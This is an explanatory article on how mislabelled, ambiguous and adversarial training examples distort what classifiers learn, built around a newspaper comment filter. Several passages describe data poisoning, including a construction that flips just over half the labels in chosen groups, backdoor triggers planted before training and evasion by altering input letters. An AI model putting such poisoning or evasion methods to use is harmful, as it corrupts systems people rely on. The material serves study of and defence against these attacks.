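# How mislabelled, ambiguous and adversarial examples teach AI systems the wrong rule

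## How a classifier learns a rule from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or website comments into acceptable and abusive. A programmer can write the sorting rule by hand for a few such tasks, but for most, nobody can state the rule precisely enough, even though people tend to recognise the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason for estimating such rules from examples. In this method, usually called supervised learning, the classifier's builders collect inputs and attach to each one a label, which is the category they want for it. An input together with its label is an example. The builders then run a training algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces the labels.

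The intended rule is the way of labelling that the builders wanted the system to learn. The learned rule is the function from inputs to labels that training produced. The algorithm has access only to the examples, not to the intended rule, so the learned rule can differ from the intended one even when the algorithm works correctly. This can happen if some labels are wrong, disputed or planted, or if a second rule fits the labels equally well.

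### A filter trained on twenty comments

Suppose a newspaper wants a filter for abusive comments and has twenty labelled comments, twelve "acceptable" and eight "abusive". To keep the arithmetic simple, the filter looks at only one feature, the number of words in the comment that appear on a list of insults.

| Listed insults in the comment | Labelled acceptable | Labelled abusive |
|---|---|---|
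| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 1 |

The candidate rules all have the form "flag the comment if it contains at least *k* insults". To compare them, the builders need a loss function, which puts a price on each answer a rule gives. The simplest is the 0–1 loss: a rule pays 1 when its answer differs from the label and 0 when the two agree. The average loss over the training examples is the training error. For a rule *h* and *m* examples, each an input *x* with a label *y*, that is

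training error of *h* = (number of examples with *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) / *m*

Flagging every comment gets twelve labels wrong, a training error of 0.60. A threshold of one insult gets five wrong (0.25), a threshold of two gets four wrong (0.20), a threshold of three gets seven wrong (0.35), and flagging nothing gets eight wrong (0.40). Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the rule with the lowest training error, which here is the threshold of two. The decision boundary, where the answer switches from one label to the other, then lies between one insult and two. In a classifier that takes in thousands of pixel values, the boundary is a complicated surface rather than a point on a line, but crossing it still switches the label. Neural networks are also trained to minimise a smoother loss than the number of mistakes, because that number doesn't show which way to adjust millions of parameters.

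A low training error is useful to the newspaper only if the filter also works on comments that nobody has written yet. The newspaper can estimate how well the filter will do on those by holding back a random part of its examples from training and measuring the error there, which is called the test error. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey chapter on the theory, explains why minimising the training error should also keep the test error low. If the sample is large enough, each rule's training error is close to its error on the whole population of inputs, so the rule with the lowest training error cannot be much worse than the best rule available.

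Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, can be used to work out how many examples are enough. For one fixed rule and *m* independent examples, the chance that the training error differs from the population error by ξ or more is at most 2·exp(−2*m*ξ²). For a difference of 20 percentage points, the bound is about 0.40 with twenty comments, which guarantees very little, and below one in a million with two hundred. A search through many candidate rules needs more examples, because each extra rule is another chance for a low training error by luck.

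All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Because they may not be, Diochnos distinguishes a rule's *risk*, which is its error against the correct labels, from its *disagreement rate*, which is its error against the labels a possibly faulty source supplies. The newspaper can measure only the disagreement rate. If the same annotators labelled the held-back comments with the same habits, a low test error means that the filter agrees with those annotators, and more data of the same kind will estimate that agreement more precisely.

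### Where labels come from

Experts are the oldest source of labels. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), medical coding and legal triage still rely on conventional classifiers trained on large datasets that experts labelled. But experts are slow and expensive, and much of the field moved to paid crowds, where many non-specialists each label a few items through an online marketplace. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) traces the shift in language research partly to work by Snow and colleagues in 2008, who found that the pooled judgements of non-experts could match expert quality on a range of tasks. The quality of crowd labels depends on this pooling, the instructions and the selection of workers.

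A website can also get labels almost for free. It can label a comment abusive once enough readers report it. It can write a crude heuristic, such as "any comment containing this slur is abusive", and apply it to a million comments overnight. Or it can use an existing classifier to label new material, producing "pseudo-labels". Diochnos warns that such sources may be biased as well as noisy, and that a biased earlier classifier can get more than half of its pseudo-labels wrong in some parts of the input space. These concentrated errors differ from scattered ones because they make the wrong label the most common one in that region.

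Language models are now commonly used to label data. *DALL* (2026), which presents one such labelling system, says that people increasingly check or correct a model's labels instead of writing their own, and may come to approve whatever the model proposes. The quality of the labels depends on the task. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini judged whether another model's answers to mathematics problems were correct, and human annotators who repeated the work on a 1,000-sample test set agreed with it on 90.9 to 94.8 per cent of items, depending on the problem set. Those problems had reference answers, and the evidence is more divided for tasks without them, such as labelling abuse. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reviews some studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers at labelling emotion and stance, and others in which small changes to the prompt shifted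 the labels and models relied on surface cues to label hate speech or sarcasm.

A tired crowd worker mislabels only the comments assigned to that worker, but a single model that misreads a prompt can repeat the error in every comment of the same type. Paying people to label the comments doesn't guarantee human judgement either, because they may use language models themselves. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowd workers relied on language models when the task was to produce text.

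### A mistake, a judgement call and a lie

Three of the twenty comments contain a single insult and are labelled "acceptable". If one of them is labelled "abusive" instead, a threshold of one insult gets four labels wrong and a threshold of two gets five wrong, so empirical risk minimisation picks the threshold of one. The filter then blocks every comment with even one listed insult.

That label could have come about in several ways. The annotator may have meant to click "acceptable" and missed. The comment may have been "you muppet", written to someone who may or may not have been a friend, and the annotator thought it abusive where a colleague would have let it through. Or the annotator may have wanted the newspaper to start blocking its ruder critics and labelled the comment accordingly. The table of twenty comments is identical in each case, and so is the filter. The table doesn't record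 why the annotator chose the label, so no algorithm can tell these cases apart from the table alone.

The newspaper's staff need to tell slips, ambiguous examples and lies apart because the remedies have little in common. A second look corrects a slip, but it does not settle an ambiguous example, where careful and informed annotators disagree and it is doubtful that any label can be called wrong. The main framework in Diochnos assumes that a fixed function gives each input exactly one correct label, which suits slips but not ambiguous examples such as "you muppet". A more general setting, agnostic learning, allows the same input to have different labels on different occasions. Dealing with a lie requires some knowledge of who supplied the label and what they stood to gain. All of this information comes from second opinions, annotators' identities and records of origin, so it is lost before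 training begins if the dataset stores only one label per input.

### Displaced boundaries, memorised exceptions and wrong features

The learned rule can be wrong in ways that look quite different from the inside, and bad labels are behind only some of them.

The filter in this example still counts insults, which is roughly what the newspaper wanted, but it draws the line in the wrong place. Such a displaced boundary harms only the inputs between the old line and the new one, which here are the comments with exactly one insult. Comments with none or two get the same answer as before. Correct labels for comments near the line would move it back.

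A more flexible rule can go wrong by memorising. Empirical risk minimisation allows the rule "flag these eight comments, word for word, and let everything else through", which has zero training error but is no better on new comments than flagging nothing. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary neural networks have more than enough capacity to memorise their training data. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one and trained several well-known network designs without changing the settings. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78 per cent on the test set, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network scored 100 per cent in training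 and about 86 per cent on the test set. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of roughly a million random labels.

Cases between those extremes are more relevant to real datasets. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a share of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and test error rose steadily with the share randomised. They suggest that the networks learned whatever regularity remained and fitted the rest by brute force. A network can therefore learn a sensible general rule and also memorise exceptions to it. Some exceptions are worth memorising. The one abusive comment in the table without a listed insult might be a correctly labelled, politely worded threat, and a filter that remembers it will catch near-copies. It is still unclear why a perfect fit so often does little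 harm on natural data, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) returns to the question a decade later. The random-label experiment rules out the easy answer that these networks can express only simple rules. In practice, the warning sign of harmful memorising is low training error combined with high test error.

That sign is absent when the learned rule relies on a different feature. Suppose the eight abusive comments all came from threads about one football club and the twelve acceptable ones came from elsewhere. The rule "flag any comment that names the club" then has a training error of zero, against 0.20 for the best insult count, so empirical risk minimisation will select it even though every label is correct. Held-back comments from the same threads would fit the rule too.

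Geirhos and colleagues created a simple example of this situation with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort the pictures by position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched category. People sort such pictures by shape, but position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) also separated the training pictures, so the network could not have inferred from them which feature was intended. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which fits the training examples by using a feature that the intended rule does not use. To expose a shortcut, the builders have to test the system on inputs where that feature no longer matches the category.

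### Noise and poisoning

When labels are wrong, it matters a good deal who or what determined which ones. Diochnos uses this to distinguish noise from poisoning. With noise, chance determines whether each example is open to corruption as it is generated, and there is no set limit on the total. A poisoner chooses which examples to add or alter, up to a maximum share fixed in advance.

Among the twenty comments, flipping one label moves the threshold from two only if the label belongs to one of the three acceptable comments with a single insult. A random flip therefore moves it 15 per cent of the time, while a poisoner who has seen the table and can choose which label to flip moves it every time.

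Diochnos works out a general version for rules that depend only on how many of an input's yes-or-no attributes are "yes", much as the filter depends only on a count. To make the learned rule fail on a share ε of all inputs, an attacker groups inputs by this count and selects groups that together make up slightly more than ε. The attacker then flips just over half of the labels in each selected group. Empirical risk minimisation gives every group its majority label, so the learned rule gets these groups wrong. Given many attributes and a large sample, the attacker therefore needs to corrupt only slightly more than ε/2 of the examples, or slightly more than 5 per cent to force an error of 10 per cent.

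This use of "noise" is a convention of the chapter and is broader than the everyday meaning. It includes deliberate mislabelling, provided that chance determines which examples the person can mislabel. For instance, a dishonest annotator who receives a random twentieth of the comments and mislabels whichever of those seem useful counts as noise. Diochnos calls this model malicious classification noise. With a finite set of candidate rules that includes the correct one, empirical risk minimisation needs no more examples against this annotator than against a coin that flips labels at the same rate, because each label the annotator leaves alone means one error fewer than the coin would have produced. In this setting, the ability to choose which examples to corrupt does more damage than malicious intent. Older work defined noise differently and included some poisoning attacks, so readers can't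 tell from the word alone which kind of adversary a theorem covers.

### Attacks during training and attacks on a finished classifier

Poisoning changes the learned rule, but an opponent can also leave the rule alone and change the input. If a comment contains two listed insults, its writer can replace a letter in one of them with a digit, which lowers the count to one and lets the comment pass. This leaves the threshold at two and works even if every training label is correct.

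NIST (2025), the United States government's standards institute, groups attacks by whether they occur during training or deployment. During training, an attacker may control some of the data or labels, or even the model's parameters or code, and attacks of this kind are forms of poisoning. During deployment the model is fixed, and an attacker who alters an input to change the prediction carries out an evasion attack. The altered input is called an adversarial example, although the classifier does not learn from it. Clean retraining undoes poisoning but does not by itself stop evasion, because a rule learned from correct labels can still have a boundary that small changes to the input will cross.

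Poisoning attacks also differ in aim. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) separates indiscriminate attacks, which lower overall accuracy, from targeted ones such as backdoors, where planted examples teach the model to respond to a specific trigger. The attacker plants these examples before training and presents the trigger afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary test inputs is a poor measure of whether a backdoor works, and the paper argues for also measuring how often the attack succeeds.

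Some recent systems take in new labelled examples after training. A tabular foundation model, which makes predictions about rows of a table, is already trained when someone uses it, and it reads a fresh set of labelled rows for each prediction. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore separates attacks on those labelled rows from attacks on the row whose label the user wants. Corrupting the labelled rows works like poisoning, though it happens after training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For such systems, it is more useful to ask which of the two the attacker altered than to ask whether the attack came before or after training.

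## Why classifiers tolerate many random label errors

Suppose the newspaper's annotators press the wrong button on one comment in five, whatever the comment contains. If the builders look for a rule that matches every label, they will probably find none, because a single wrong label can eliminate even the correct rule. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, instead chose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. They proved that, given enough examples, this works when the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels.

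### The better rule still has the lower score

Their model of random label noise flips each label independently with the same probability η, which is less than one half. Take a rule with true error *d*, meaning that it gives the wrong answer on a share *d* of all inputs. With two categories, this rule disagrees with a noisy label in two situations. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability *d*(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − *d*)η. Adding the two gives

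measured disagreement = *d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + (1 − 2η)*d*

Noise therefore adds the same amount, η, to every rule's score and shrinks the differences between rules by the factor 1 − 2η. For two rules with true errors of 5 and 15 per cent, the formula gives these scores:

| Noise rate η | Score of the 5% rule | Score of the 15% rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
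| 0.2 | 23% | 29% | 6 |
| 0.4 | 41% | 43% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The better rule ranks higher at every noise rate below one half, but its lead shrinks as the rate rises. At one half the labels are random, and above it the ranking reverses. Diochnos points out that the ranking holds even if none of the candidate rules is perfect. But it depends on the noise rate η being the same for every comment. If the rate varies with the input, a worse rule can rank first.

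The newspaper can use the same formula to interpret its own test results. If a filter disagrees with 23 per cent of the labels and η = 0.2, its true error is (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 5 per cent. If the newspaper doesn't know η, it can estimate it, because a perfect rule disagrees with the labels as often as the labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts by assuming that η is below 1/4 and checks whether the best rule's disagreement rate is below that limit by a safe margin. If it isn't, the limit rises to 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half each time. Estimating η this way assumes that a correct rule is among the candidates. Otherwise the estimate combines the annotators' errors with the best rule's own.

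### The price in extra data

A gap of two points is easy to miss in a small sample, so the learner needs more examples as noise increases. Diochnos gives the number that is enough as

*m* ≥ 2 ln(2|*H*|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here *m* is the number of examples and |*H*| is the number of candidate rules, which must be finite and include the correct one. The learned rule should have a true error below ε, and δ is the acceptable probability of ending up with a worse one. If only an upper limit on the noise rate is known, that limit replaces η.

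The bound follows from the identity. The correct rule has an expected score of η, and any rule with true error of ε or more has an expected score at least ε(1 − 2η) higher. If every rule's score on the sample is within half that gap of its expected score, none of those rules can score lower than the correct one. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a single rule's score is further off than that, and multiplying by |*H*| bounds the chance that this happens for any rule. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

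With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 2,120 examples as η approaches zero. The sample size rises to about 5,890 at η = 0.2, an increase by a factor of 1/0.6², or 2.8. At η = 0.4 it is about 53,000, or 25 times as many as when η is near zero. The number of candidate rules has much less effect because the sample size grows only with its logarithm. Having a million candidates instead of a thousand would raise each figure by about two-thirds.

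These multiples compare values of the same formula, and the learner needs even fewer examples when all labels are known to be correct. It can then discard a rule at its first mistake, so (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ) examples are enough, about 100 in this case. Part of the jump from 100 to 2,120 comes from the method of proof, since Angluin and Laird report a tighter bound by Laird that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

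### Finding the best-fitting rule

The bound guarantees that the rule with the fewest disagreements is good, but it doesn't provide a way to find that rule. With 30 possible properties, there are more than a billion rules of the form "accept a comment only if it has all of these properties". Angluin and Laird proved that finding the one with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case without the running time growing enormously as the number of properties increases. Their proof uses a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to pick the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a picked point. They translate any such network into labelled examples whose best-fitting rule would solve the puzzle.

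A learner can sometimes avoid the search. When the rule is a list of conditions, Angluin and Laird test each condition separately. Suppose the correct rule requires an acceptable comment to contain no threat. Every comment with a threat is then abusive, so only a share η of those comments will be mislabelled "acceptable". If a condition does not belong in the rule and would reject many good comments, a clearly higher share of the comments that fail it will be labelled "acceptable", and the learner drops the condition. This is fast because there are far fewer conditions than combinations of conditions. The finished rule may not have the fewest disagreements with the labels, but with high probability its true error is below ε.

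### Boosting and the cost of confident mistakes

Most practical algorithms avoid the hard search in another way, by minimising a smoother loss than the number of mistakes. Boosting is a family of methods that combine many simple rules into a weighted vote. The margin of an example is the strength of the vote for its label, and is negative when the vote goes the other way. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, gives each example a loss of e^(−margin). This loss is convex, like the others in common use, and the loss on a mistake keeps growing as the vote becomes more confident. Under the 0–1 loss, the correct rule's loss on a mislabelled example is 1, however confident the rule is.

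Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed how much harm this difference can do. For every loss in a broad class of convex losses that includes AdaBoost's, and every noise rate between zero and one half, they constructed a set of four examples that a booster learns perfectly from clean labels but of which it gets two wrong when trained on noisy labels.

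All four examples are positive, and each has two scores that the booster can weight. One example is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number chosen to suit the loss and the noise rate. A vote that uses only the first score classifies all four correctly. But label noise marks a share η of the copies of (1, 0) as negative, and a heavy weight on the first score produces a large loss on each of those copies, so the booster keeps that weight small. Adding weight to the second score still reduces the loss on the example at (γ, 5γ), and when the second weight exceeds the first, the two examples at (γ, −γ) are misclassified. More data does not help, because the flawed vote has the lowest expected loss.

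Stopping the booster early does not prevent this failure, and neither does capping the total weight in advance. Long and Servedio also tested a version with 21 yes-or-no features and 10 per cent noise, in which a plain majority vote of the features matches every original label. Over 100 generated datasets, AdaBoost's training error averaged 33 per cent, and two boosters with gentler losses, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, averaged 30 and 27 per cent.

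Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, dispute the lesson that many researchers drew from this. They attribute the failure to restricting the booster to weighted votes over fixed features, not to the loss or the algorithm. Long and Servedio's own account is compatible with that reading. They note that a booster free to use any function could keep the loss equally low on all its errors. They also point to boosters that build a branching sequence of tests and tolerate random noise at any rate below one half. The theorem is therefore a warning about combining a convex loss with a limited set of rules.

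### Losses that keep the ranking

The identity suggests what a safer loss would look like. Write φ(*z*) for the charge on an example with margin *z*. If noise flips the label, the margin changes sign, so the expected charge is (1 − η)φ(*z*) + ηφ(−*z*). Suppose that φ(*z*) and φ(−*z*) always add up to the same constant *C*. Then

expected charge = η*C* + (1 − 2η)φ(*z*)

which is the Angluin–Laird identity again, with the loss in place of the error. Noise shifts and shrinks every rule's expected loss in the same way, so the rule with the lowest expected loss stays the same. The 0–1 loss has this property, with *C* = 1. So does the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^*z*), which levels off for very wrong answers. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−*z*)), which LogitBoost uses, does not. Its two charges add up to about 1.4 when the margin is zero and to about 5.0 when the margin is 5, so random flips penalise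 confidence itself.

These losses have drawbacks. The sigmoid loss is not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution, and examples that the current rule gets badly wrong have little effect on training. The unhinged loss, 1 − *z*, has the property and is convex, but it keeps falling as margins grow, even on examples that are already right. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, review results in which robust losses of this kind gave poor accuracy even on clean data. They add that the main guarantees for these losses assume uniform noise and very large samples. Instead of relying on such a loss, their booster looks for the vote with the lowest worst-case error and limits how strong any vote can be, so that no single example can dominate. They also prove a finite-sample bound on the harm from wrong labels, which loosens as the share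 of such labels grows.

### Networks that can fit any labels

Neural networks with two output categories usually minimise the logistic loss too, but Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't cover them because they learn their own features. The sample bound is also of little use for them. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels for *n* examples of *d* numbers each. The lowest possible training disagreement for a network of that size is therefore zero rather than η, and many rules reach it, including useless ones, so counting disagreements with the training labels can't distinguish between them. The identity still holds on held-back examples, whose labels the network has had no chance to memorise.

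Their 2016 experiments, in which image classifiers fitted completely random labels, showed that ordinary training does find such useless rules. It also finds them easily, since random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks even fitted labels attached to images of random pixels, and did so faster than they fitted random labels on real photographs, perhaps because random images resemble one another less. Regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage complicated rules, did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. A regularised network still fitted about 90 per cent of the random ImageNet labels, although one older design, AlexNet, failed to fit random CIFAR10 labels under a penalty on large weights.

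For the same reason, a bound that depends on |*H*| cannot explain why these networks do well on real labels. If training could reach only a small set of rules, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues, training error on the random labels would have been high.

### Patterns before exceptions

Classifiers may tolerate random label errors partly because of the order in which networks learn. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network for a single pass through its data from each of 100 starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs or labels, error rates varied much less between examples. The easy examples probably share a simple pattern that the network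 learns in its first pass, whereas randomly labelled examples share little that it can learn.

Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. Networks trained on noise also had many more inputs close to a decision boundary, which is relevant to how easily an attacker can fool them. The researchers found that carefully tuned regularisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, could limit how well networks fit noise without harming performance on real data. This qualifies the earlier result, in which regularisation at ordinary settings did not prevent most of the memorising.

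Early stopping uses this order. After each pass through the training data, the builders measure the network's error on held-back examples, and they keep the version with the lowest error, even if the training error is still falling. Ideally, that version has learned the common patterns but has not yet memorised many wrong labels. The held-back labels may also contain random errors. By the identity, the builders can still use them to rank the versions correctly on average, but they need more held-back examples to tell the versions apart.

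Early stopping cannot distinguish wrong labels from rare but correct ones. The politely worded threat in the newspaper's data contains no listed insult, so a network would learn it late, as it would a wrong label. Early stopping also helps less when there are few wrong labels to memorise. Zhang and colleagues found that it could improve results on true labels when they used no other regularisation, but that it did not necessarily help on CIFAR10.

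### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Networks can tolerate far more noise than one label in five. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and still reached test accuracy above 90 per cent.

If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, then out of every 101 labels on pictures of a 7, about 11 will be "7" and about 10 will be each of the other digits. About 89 per cent of the labels are wrong, but the correct label is still the most common one, so a network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will be right. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that for *K* categories and evenly spread errors, certain networks approach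 the best possible accuracy as long as the probability of a wrong label is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. This limit is Angluin and Laird's one half for two categories and 90 per cent for ten, so an error rate of 89 per cent is too high for two categories but just low enough for ten. The proof concerns data that grow without limit, so it doesn't guarantee this accuracy for a dataset of a given size.

Dataset size probably explains why this result looks so different from that of Zhang and colleagues, whose test error rose steadily as they randomised more labels. They kept the number of photographs fixed, so each random label replaced a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues report that training under heavy noise needs a considerably larger dataset, with the increase depending on how diluted the correct labels are. More data helps because a margin as narrow as 11 votes to 10 is hard to detect in a small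 sample.

Fine-tuning a language model usually involves a few thousand examples, which is much closer to having a fixed dataset. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model of about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle it. They replaced some of the labels on 2,818 training examples with other options chosen at random. Accuracy with the original labels was 86.9 per cent. Replacing 10 per cent of the labels lowered it by 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing 20 per cent lowered it by 3.4 points, and replacing 40 per cent lowered it by 8.7 points.

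At the highest noise rate, accuracy was therefore about 78 per cent, although some 1,690 labels were still correct. The same model scored 84.8 per cent when Khan and Misri trained it on 1,413 examples with their original labels, and about 80 per cent on 564. Heavy random noise did about as much harm as throwing away four-fifths of the data, and removing just the mislabelled examples would have avoided most of that harm. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, though, while the figures for 2,818, 1,413 and 564 examples with their original labels average two or four runs. Another language model wrote and labelled all the messages, and the fine-tuned model picks an option instead of composing text, so the study is weak evidence about chatbots. The kind of error also mattered. When Khan and Misri gave 20 per cent of the examples the wrong option that the model was already most likely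 to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from the same number of evenly spread errors.

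## Label errors that follow a pattern

Suppose one comment in ten on the newspaper's site quotes an insult to object to it. The newspaper wants to publish these comments, but its annotators read quickly, notice the insult and label 60 per cent of them "abusive". They label every other comment correctly, so only 6 per cent of all labels are wrong. Rule A is correct on every comment. Rule B gives the same answers except that it flags every comment that quotes an insult, so it is wrong on a tenth of all comments.

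Rule A disagrees with the wrong labels, which are 6 per cent of the total. Rule B disagrees only with the correct labels on comments that quote an insult, which are 4 per cent of the total. Empirical risk minimisation therefore picks rule B. Random errors would not have this effect, even at a much higher rate:

| Label errors | Share of labels that are wrong | Rule A disagrees with | Rule B disagrees with |
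|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of comments that quote an insult | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| 6% of all comments, at random | 6% | 6% | 14.8% |
| 40% of all comments, at random | 40% | 40% | 42% |

More data helps against random errors, but here it only makes the system more likely to choose the wrong rule. Among 1,000 training comments, about 100 quote an insult, and the chance that most of those have the wrong label is about 97 per cent. With 10,000 comments, the chance is close to 100 per cent. Rule B would also score better on held-back comments if the same annotators had labelled them.

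The system learns the wrong rule if more than half of the labels within the group are wrong, regardless of how common errors are overall. If the annotators mislabelled 40 per cent of the comments that quote an insult, rule A would fit the labels better, with an error rate of 4 per cent against 6 per cent. When a shared habit leads annotators to mislabel more than half of a group, the effect is the same as in Diochnos's example, where a poisoner deliberately flips just over half of the labels in chosen groups.

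### Error rates that vary with the category or the input

In class-conditional noise, the error rate depends only on the correct category. For example, annotators who hesitate to call anything abusive might mislabel many abusive comments but few acceptable ones. Diochnos notes that theorists usually require the two categories' error rates to add up to less than one, so one of them can exceed one half.

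Massart noise allows a different error rate η(*x*) for each input *x*, as long as every rate stays below some ceiling lower than one half. This suits tasks in which some inputs are harder to label than others. Unbounded input-dependent noise has no such ceiling, so the annotators' usual answer to some inputs can be wrong.

The Angluin–Laird identity shows why the ceiling matters. When each input has its own error rate η(*x*), getting an input wrong changes a rule's expected disagreement with the labels in proportion to 1 − 2η(*x*). This is positive whenever η(*x*) is below one half, so under Massart noise the correct rule still has the lowest expected disagreement. For the comments that quote an insult, η(*x*) is 0.6 and 1 − 2η(*x*) is −0.2. Rule B is wrong about these comments, which make up a tenth of the total, and this lowers its expected disagreement by 2 points, which is its whole lead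 over rule A.

Massart noise can still change how imperfect rules rank against each other. If annotators mislabel 40 per cent of the comments that quote an insult, rule B disagrees with 6 per cent of all labels. A rule that is wrong on 5 per cent of comments, all of them correctly labelled, disagrees with 9 per cent of all labels. If rule A were not among the candidates, the builders would choose rule B over a rule with half as many errors.

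Finding a good rule quickly is also harder. Diochnos describes an algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues as a major breakthrough. It learns linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The algorithm guarantees a rule whose rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is at most slightly above the ceiling on η(*x*). In the example just given, that ceiling is at least 40 per cent, although rule A disagrees with only 4 per cent of the labels.

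### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If the builders know the error rates for each category, they can allow for them during training. A transition matrix lists the probability of each recorded label for each correct category. Suppose the hesitant annotators have this one:

| Correct category | Labelled "acceptable" | Labelled "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Abusive | 0.6 | 0.4 |

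Most abusive comments are labelled "acceptable", so ordinary training would produce a filter that lets everything through. But abusive comments are still labelled "abusive" four times as often as acceptable ones are. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to use this difference.

Their backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. For the 0–1 loss, this gives the following charges:

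| Recorded label | Charge for letting the comment through | Charge for flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| Abusive | 3 | −2 |

An abusive comment has a 60 per cent chance of being labelled "acceptable". The average penalty is 0.6 × (−1/3) + 0.4 × 3 = 1 for letting it through and 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0 for flagging it. For an acceptable comment, the average penalty is 0 for letting it through and 1 for flagging it. Correct labels would have produced the same penalties. Patrini and colleagues proved that this method works for any loss function if the matrix has an inverse. A matrix for two categories has an inverse unless both rows are the same, in which case the labels carry no information. When the rows are nearly the same, the penalties for individual labels become very large, and the learner needs many more examples before they average out.

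Forward correction changes the network's predictions instead. If the network gives a comment an 80 per cent chance of being abusive, then according to the matrix, the probability that annotators would label it "abusive" is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34. Training compares this 34 per cent with the recorded label, but the finished filter uses the 80 per cent. Patrini and colleagues proved that the best network under this loss is also the best one for correct labels, if it is flexible enough. In their experiments on images and film reviews, forward correction generally did better than backward correction, perhaps because it avoids inverting the matrix.

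Neither correction helps if the errors depend on something other than the category. Suppose 80 per cent of all comments are acceptable, including the 10 per cent that quote an insult. The annotators mislabel 6 out of 80, or 7.5 per cent, of the acceptable comments and none of the abusive ones. With backward correction at these rates, the average loss is 0.43 for flagging a comment that quotes an insult and 0.57 for letting it through. The model therefore still learns rule B, because the matrix spreads the error over all acceptable comments when it affects only some of them.

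### Why the labels alone do not reveal the matrix

Suppose the annotators labelled 40 per cent of the comments with listed insults "abusive", and 10 per cent of those without. The matrix above would explain this if every comment with a listed insult was abusive and every other comment was acceptable. But the annotators may have made no mistakes, in which case only 40 per cent of the comments with listed insults are abusive. A filter that looks only for listed insults should flag all the comments containing them if the matrix is right, and none if the annotators made no mistakes. The recorded labels would be the same either way, so the newspaper could not find out which explanation is right by collecting more of them.

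Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, make the more general point that different error rates, combined with different mixtures of inputs in each category, can produce identical data. According to *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021), one can calculate the correct label probabilities from the noisy ones if the noise transition matrix is known, but estimating both the matrix and the correct probabilities requires a further assumption.

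Builders usually assume that each category has anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to it. Any other label on such an input is an error, so the shares of each label recorded there give one row of the matrix. To find an anchor point for "abusive", builders train a model on the noisy labels, pick the input with the highest estimated probability of that label, and treat it as certainly abusive. In the example, the highest probability is 40 per cent, so this method would recover the matrix above. It would produce the same matrix even if the annotators had made no mistakes, and the matrix would then be wrong.

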